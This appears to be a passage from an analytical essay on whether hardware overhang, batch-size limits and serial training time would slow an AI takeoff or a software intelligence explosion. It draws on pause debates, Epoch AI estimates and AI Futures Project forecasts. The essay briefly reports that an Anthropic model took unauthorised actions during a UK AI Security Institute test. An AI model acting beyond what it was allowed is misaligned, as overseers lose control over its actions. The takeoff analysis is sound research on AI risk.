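*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes the argument more formally. It measures capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed level, so if a pause holds back software, developers need more money or better chips to get there. Many possible software improvements are then still undiscovered when takeoff begins, and the larger training cluster can run more AI researchers to find them.

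In one test, developers use up the room for extra investment three times faster before takeoff, and the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute per year. When the model includes the extra AI researchers, the maximum rises from 24 to 52. The post argues that a pause in software progress would have a similar effect. It also warns that the absolute numbers are illustrative, and they are far too high to treat as forecasts.

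The number of extra researchers depends on assuming that every training run takes the same time. A hundred times the investment then pays for ten times the data, a model ten times larger and, after training, enough chips to run ten times as many copies. The batch limit makes it harder to keep training time constant. If the batch grows as D^0.47, where D is the amount of data, and each step still takes five seconds, the run takes 3.4 times as long and can use only about 30 times the chips. Those chips can run only three times as many copies of the larger model.

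In the model, research speed grows with the square root of the number of copies. Ten times as many copies make research about 3.2 times faster, but three times as many make it only 1.7 times faster. So the batch limit could remove a good part of the speedup. It would remove much less if engineers shortened the steps or if the developer had other chips to run copies on.

The post was based on 33 hours of work, and its author thought it might be wrong in important ways and suspected that it greatly overestimates the effect of extra copies. A critic objected that the post's model treats the room for extra investment as fixed. Global spending on AI chips was doubling every couple of years, so that room kept growing, and the critic concluded that the model underestimates the benefit of raising spending early.

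### Replies in defence of pauses

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that the obvious first effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI, and that anyone who expects a side effect to outweigh this delay needs to show why. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive within the next few years, a pause of that length would delay it, whatever happens afterwards.

The post also gives reasons to doubt that chips would accumulate as expected. A pause would reduce demand for new hardware, research and engineering tools, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to be done in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to catch up after a pause as they would have needed without one.

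Commenters disagreed about demand, arguing that people also buy these chips for video games and for running existing models, and that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. They are probably right about a short pause, because factories and data centres already under construction would still open. A ban that people expected to last a decade would be much more likely to discourage investment.

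The batch limit is most relevant to the reply's argument that safety researchers lose much time only if developers use up an overhang within months, or perhaps a year at most, and that developers are unlikely to do so. Suppose a pause ends when a developer has a hundred times as many chips. Even with the batch limit, a run with a hundred times the computation takes only the 69 to 128 days calculated earlier, well under Epoch AI's nine-month ceiling. Without the pause, a hundredfold increase would take about three years at recent growth rates. The batch limit therefore slows the jump a little, but the delay is too short to support the reply's argument.

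Caution could add more time than the batch-size limit does. A developer might first train a model with ten times the computation, then use the lessons from that run to train one with a hundred times. If the batch size follows the D^0.47 law and the steps don't get shorter, the two runs together take about ten months. Safety tests between the runs would add more time.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It rejects the argument for a different reason. It predicts that intelligence will have thresholds, like the one human ancestors crossed when they went from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence over many generations, which was quick by the standards of evolution. Keeping every chip busy wouldn't prevent such a jump. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter systems to run. There is plenty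 of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

The batch limit hardly affects this reply. If a new algorithm cuts the computation needed for a given ability a thousandfold, an existing cluster can easily handle the training. The supplement also rejects the fourth premise of the argument against pausing. According to the supplement, nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building more capable systems sooner probably wouldn't teach anyone how. It describes safety research as work that must also proceed in sequence, which is a reason to want more years before the dangerous systems arrive.

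### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies actually paused training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

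Pauses of three months or less create almost no overhang. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was growing about 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, a developer gains about 3% more hardware in two weeks, 9% in six weeks and 22% in three months. A hundredfold increase would take almost six years. The batch limit is also irrelevant to these pauses, because a run with 22% more computation needs hardly any more steps than the one it replaces.

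In the 2026 debate about pacing AI development, the overhang argument is therefore weak against pauses of weeks or months. It has more force against a years-long ban on training while chip production continues. Better algorithms could still make the first training run after a short pause more capable than extra hardware alone would, but developers would have found many of those algorithms without the pause.

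### How much hardware is actually spare?

An overhang requires chips that a developer could quickly move to a new use. The chips can already be in use, as long as their owner is willing to give up that work. The surplus looks very different for the world as a whole than for one company.

According to Epoch AI, the chipmaker TSMC produced between 1 and 2 million H100s in 2024. That is 60 to 125 times as many as were in the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, but only 10 to 20 times as many as in xAI's Colossus, which began with over 100,000. The chips went to many buyers in many places, so no developer could have used them all in one training run without a government taking control of them or an unusual degree of cooperation.

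A single company has much less to spare. Epoch AI expected leading developers to keep increasing their training computation fivefold each year for another one or two years by devoting a larger share of their hardware to training, even if their total stock of hardware grew more slowly. If the stock grows 2.2-fold each year, this implies they could raise that share two- to fivefold. The true figure is probably lower, since longer runs and better chips account for some of the growth. A fivefold increase in computation would need only about 1.5 times as many steps.

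To get more than that, a developer has to buy or build. These are Epoch AI's estimates of how long it takes:

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
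| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay on average. If past growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects these delays to push it to about 2035.

Investors are also likely to be cautious. The second phase of Colossus took nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund increases closer to tenfold and to see what each one earns before paying for the next. Jones's first premise, that companies had barely begun to spend what they could afford, was much truer in 2020, when the leading model cost $5 million.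 By 2025, OpenAI alone had over $15 billion of computing hardware.

Lead times can be shorter. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, and a determined government might speed up even larger projects. But a developer that has to build a hundred times more hardware will probably wait years for chips, while the batch limit adds at most a couple of months to the training run.

A long pause on training could reverse this. If companies kept building hardware throughout, most of the wait for it would be over when the pause ended, leaving only the time needed to connect the chips, find enough text and complete the training steps. For this reason, one commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* preferred a pause on new chip factories over a pause on training runs. If a large factory opens five years late, its owners can't make up the lost time nearly as easily as a software developer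 can.

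## Does serial training time slow AI research done by AI?

The batch limit adds a couple of months at most to a single large training run. It could matter more if superhuman AI comes only after many runs, with each model helping to build its successor. In that case, AI systems look for better algorithms, their developer uses what they find to train a new model, and the new model does the next round of research faster. If this loop keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, it is a software intelligence explosion. Every round that needs a full training run takes serial time, however many AI researchers the developer has.

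### How many generations fit in a year?

Suppose a training run takes three months, and each model has to be finished before it can work on the next. At most four generations then fit in a year, or three if each run also has to wait for a month of research. Based on Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs now take about seven and a half months, which would allow fewer than two generations a year, though a developer in a hurry could choose shorter runs.

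Better algorithms can raise the cap. If research makes training four times as efficient, the developer can train a model with four times the effective compute in the same 90 days, train an equally good model in about 23 days, or do some of each. This table covers the next four generations, assuming that researchers find another fourfold gain before each run:

| Use of each fourfold gain | Length of the four runs, in days | Total | Effective compute of the fourth model |
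|---|---|---|---|
| All on stronger models | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 360 days | 256 times |
| Half on strength, half on speed | 45, 23, 11, 6 | 84 days | 16 times |
| All on speed | 23, 6, 1.4, 0.4 | 30 days | unchanged |

After three months, the developer who splits the gains is ahead, with 16 times the effective compute instead of 4. But researchers would have to find each fourfold gain during the previous run, and runs soon take only days. If a fourfold gain always takes 90 days to find, research replaces training as the main delay.

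Shortening a run also requires keeping the same chips busy with a smaller job. Suppose a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts both the model and the data by a factor of ten. The hypothetical 58-day run would then train 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. With the same 3,000 chips and batches of 10 million tokens, it would take 100,000 steps of half a second each, or about 14 hours. That batch is only slightly above the 20% threshold for that much text, which is about 8 million tokens under the D^0.47 law. The same gain would cut the run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 130,000 chips from seven and a half months to just over two days. With a batch of 4 million tokens, each step would take about 0.14 seconds, close to the efficient minimum of 0.12. So developers could probably use about a hundredfold gain in algorithms to shorten runs before serial time limited further reductions.

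### Forethought's estimate of the slowdown

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, approaches the problem in two ways. The first is a theoretical argument based on a standard growth model, in which new ideas get harder to find but better AIs do more of the searching. Under the note's median assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

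Retraining adds a second stage to the cycle. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, research and training must each take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency make research twice as fast, and the developer uses a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run. Needing six doublings instead of five makes acceleration take about 20% longer. The delay is more serious in extreme scenarios where one doubling would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

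This argument assumes that developers can parallelise training well enough to halve its length each time. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. By the calculation above, developers could halve training time six or seven times, enough for the argument to hold through much of an intelligence explosion.

The second approach uses two spreadsheet models. Both start with an AI trained with 10²⁹ FLOP that can do all AI research, and assume that training algorithms initially double in efficiency roughly every month, about ten times the 2025 rate. In one model, better algorithms make the AI more productive immediately, while in the other they help only as the developer uses them for further training. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model, though real systems would hit some other limit first.

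| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Forethought says these results differ from the 20% figure because developers in the theoretical argument shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, while in the spreadsheets research suddenly becomes ten times faster when runs are still long. Serial training time therefore causes the most delay if automation arrives abruptly, which is also when an overhang would be most dangerous.

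Some of the spreadsheet slowdown may come from how the chips are divided rather than from waiting. The version with retraining splits its chips evenly between research and training, while the version without it uses all of them for research. Halving the research effort could by itself double the time, which would account for most of the slowdown with 30-day runs. Also, for the 100-day case, the text describes a hundredfold increase in effective training after 200 days, but the accompanying table shows a thirteenfold increase.

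### Improving a model without starting again

Developers can continue training an existing model with better algorithms instead of training every new model from scratch, and this is what the retraining spreadsheet represents. The gains come slowly at first because the original training was so large. After 60 days, each FLOP of new training is worth four of the old ones, but total effective training has grown by only 60%. After 100 days, it has grown 2.5-fold. Some discoveries also can't be added to an existing model, since a network with a different structure may not be able to use the old parameters.

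Reinforcement learning can also improve an existing model, and the developer can repeat it without redoing the text training. However, each step still has to wait for rollouts, and the gains eventually level off.

The quickest improvements leave the parameters almost unchanged. Developers can write better prompts, give the model better tools, or store its parameters with fewer digits so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Forethought left these improvements out of its estimates with retraining and thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff if they are large enough. The column without retraining shows what would happen if every improvement were of this kind. Real progress would probably fall between the columns, depending on how many new ideas need new parameters.

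### Experiments side by side and one after another

Between full training runs, researchers have to test their ideas. A trial that uses 1% of the hypothetical run's computation takes about 14 hours on all 3,000 chips, or about six days on 300. The lab can complete ten trials in about six days whether it runs them in parallel or one after another. Running them one after another is better if each result helps researchers choose the next trial, but parallel trials are just as good if they already know what they want to test.

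With ten times the chips, the lab could run 100 trials in those six days, but it couldn't make every trial ten times shorter. At the efficient minimum of 0.12 seconds a step, each trial would still take more than three hours with the same batch size. The lab could run a few thousand trials one after another in a year, which is enough unless AI researchers think so fast that three hours is a long wait.

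The lab can run far fewer large trials. A trial at a hundredth of the scale of the 10²⁷ FLOP run takes just over two days on the lab's entire cluster of 130,000 chips, so about 160 fit in a year, whether they run together or in sequence. With more researchers, the lab could choose these trials better, but it couldn't run more of them without more chips or more efficient algorithms.

### How much would faster researchers help?

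Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, used three imaginary companies to think about the value of faster researchers:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | median at a leading lab | a normal mixture | the world's best 100 |
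| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times faster than people. SlowCorp has fewer and slower researchers than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, having more, faster ones should help at least as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

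The comparison deliberately leaves out the batch limit. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five years on a training run with 50,000 chips. The real lab would have to do the same work in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the run can be parallelised that far. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore both this advantage for AutomatedCorp and SlowCorp's difficulty fitting its work into a week.

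If we don't ignore it, serial experiments could take away much of the speed-up. To a researcher who thinks 50 times faster than a person, a one-day experiment lasts 50 days and a three-month training run lasts more than 12 years. Suppose a project alternates between thinking and waiting for results, and only the thinking gets 50 times faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/50)

Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting. If waiting takes half the time, the project goes only twice as fast. If it takes 10%, the project goes 8.5 times as fast, and a twentyfold speed-up requires a share of about 3%. Once thought is fast, the share of time spent waiting therefore matters more than the speed of thought. The calculation underestimates the speed-up, however, because better researchers would need fewer experiments and could prepare for several possible results in advance.

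Commenters on the post raised this problem and several others. One commenter thought that a training run generally can't go ten times faster with ten times the chips, because moving data becomes the bottleneck, and couldn't set that aside when imagining SlowCorp. The earlier calculations suggest that this limit applies to runs on today's largest clusters, but not to every run.

Another objection is that SlowCorp would do badly partly because today's methods were developed for a different ratio of chips to researchers. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't complete even a normal training run in its week. The commenter argued that if AI research had always worked under these constraints, frontier runs would be far more parallel and might finish in a day. SlowCorp would then be less slow, which would weaken the case that AutomatedCorp would be fast. The same argument is encouraging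 for a developer with a hardware overhang, because it suggests that methods for using many chips quickly may be possible but researchers have had little reason to develop them.

The most serious criticism is that many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so the number of experiments near frontier scale may limit progress more than total computation does. One commenter guessed that labs usually prove new training algorithms within a factor of 100 of the final scale, though without first-hand evidence. Another doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2 (2019), which weren't capable enough to show whether such methods worked.

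Greenblatt replied that if this were strictly true, most past progress would be irrelevant to powerful AI, yet developers still use transformers and mixtures of experts. The lab could also lower its target for the final run to about 10²⁵ FLOP, so that it could run many experiments near that scale. Greenblatt estimated that the final run would then use about 1,000 times less computation, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That is a large loss, but it could be worthwhile if research really went 20 times faster.

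Some methods need a capable model, but better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train one. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that AutomatedCorp could train a model roughly as useful as GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips. The real lab behind the analogy has 10 million chips, so it could run thousands of these experiments at once and observe effects that can't be seen in GPT-2.

Adding researchers also brings the coordination problems that Trammell described. If the penalty for working in parallel is severe, having 50 times as many researchers is worth only about as much as a fivefold increase in their speed. Greenblatt accepted that this could be a problem but noted that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also much faster and better. The penalty, whatever its size, does not change how long each experiment takes.

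### What the AI Futures Project's models assume

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has the most detailed public model of this loop. In the December 2025 version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI first automates coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments, which the group calls research taste. The result is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research by itself. The last stage runs from SAR to superintelligence, which surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

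The model treats computation for experiments as a bottleneck. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding skill help less and less, because the lab can't run all the experiments its AIs could write. In the fastest simulations, research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and superintelligence follows SAR within months. In others, progress slows until the lab gets more chips.

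Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. At the time, the forecasting model assumed that better algorithms could be used immediately, without a new training run. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected this in August by simulating the leading AI model's training run, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the forecasting model still left out other serial delays, and he set a minimum of six months, with 25% probability, between automated coding and an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

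In November, the forecast timelines became much shorter even though the model now included training time. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. All of them now expect SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

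The observed speed-up of 1.7 already includes the time Anthropic spends on training and experiments, so serial delays are not a reason to discount it. Those delays could still become more important as everything else gets faster. If both milestones are to arrive in 2027, they must be less than a year apart, which is enough time for only one training run of seven and a half months or a few three-month runs. The faster forecasts therefore depend on shorter runs, or on improvements that don't need a full run. METR's figure is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model had been wrong highly preliminary.

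### Comparing a deliberate wait with training time

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 work on the gradient noise scale and now runs Anthropic, has proposed adding serial time on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a legal speed limit that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.

The wait is about as long as the three-month run in the earlier example. If training of each new generation can't begin until the previous generation's wait ends, the cap falls from four generations a year to between 2 and 2.4. With ten-day runs, it falls from 36 to about four or five. Better algorithms can shorten a training run but not the wait, so the rule would slow the loop most when training runs are short. For comparison, the batch limit added between 11 and 70 days to the hypothetical run with a hundred times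 the computation.

The older model can continue doing research during the wait. In the AI Futures Project's model, applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay SAR by a median of about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). A 14-day wait kept up throughout takeoff would delay SAR by about two weeks and the white-collar milestone by about four.

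Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate, because the waits would add up to only 84 days if six more generations separate today's models from the dangerous ones. Lifland gets a smaller delay because research continues between generations.

Delaying the training run itself has much less effect. In the same model, postponing one text-training run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. One likely reason is that the postponed run can use six more weeks of algorithmic progress, and the chips can run experiments in the meantime. If that estimate is roughly right, a few extra weeks of serial training time would also delay an automated lab's progress by much less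 than a few weeks, as long as its best available models keep doing research during the training run.
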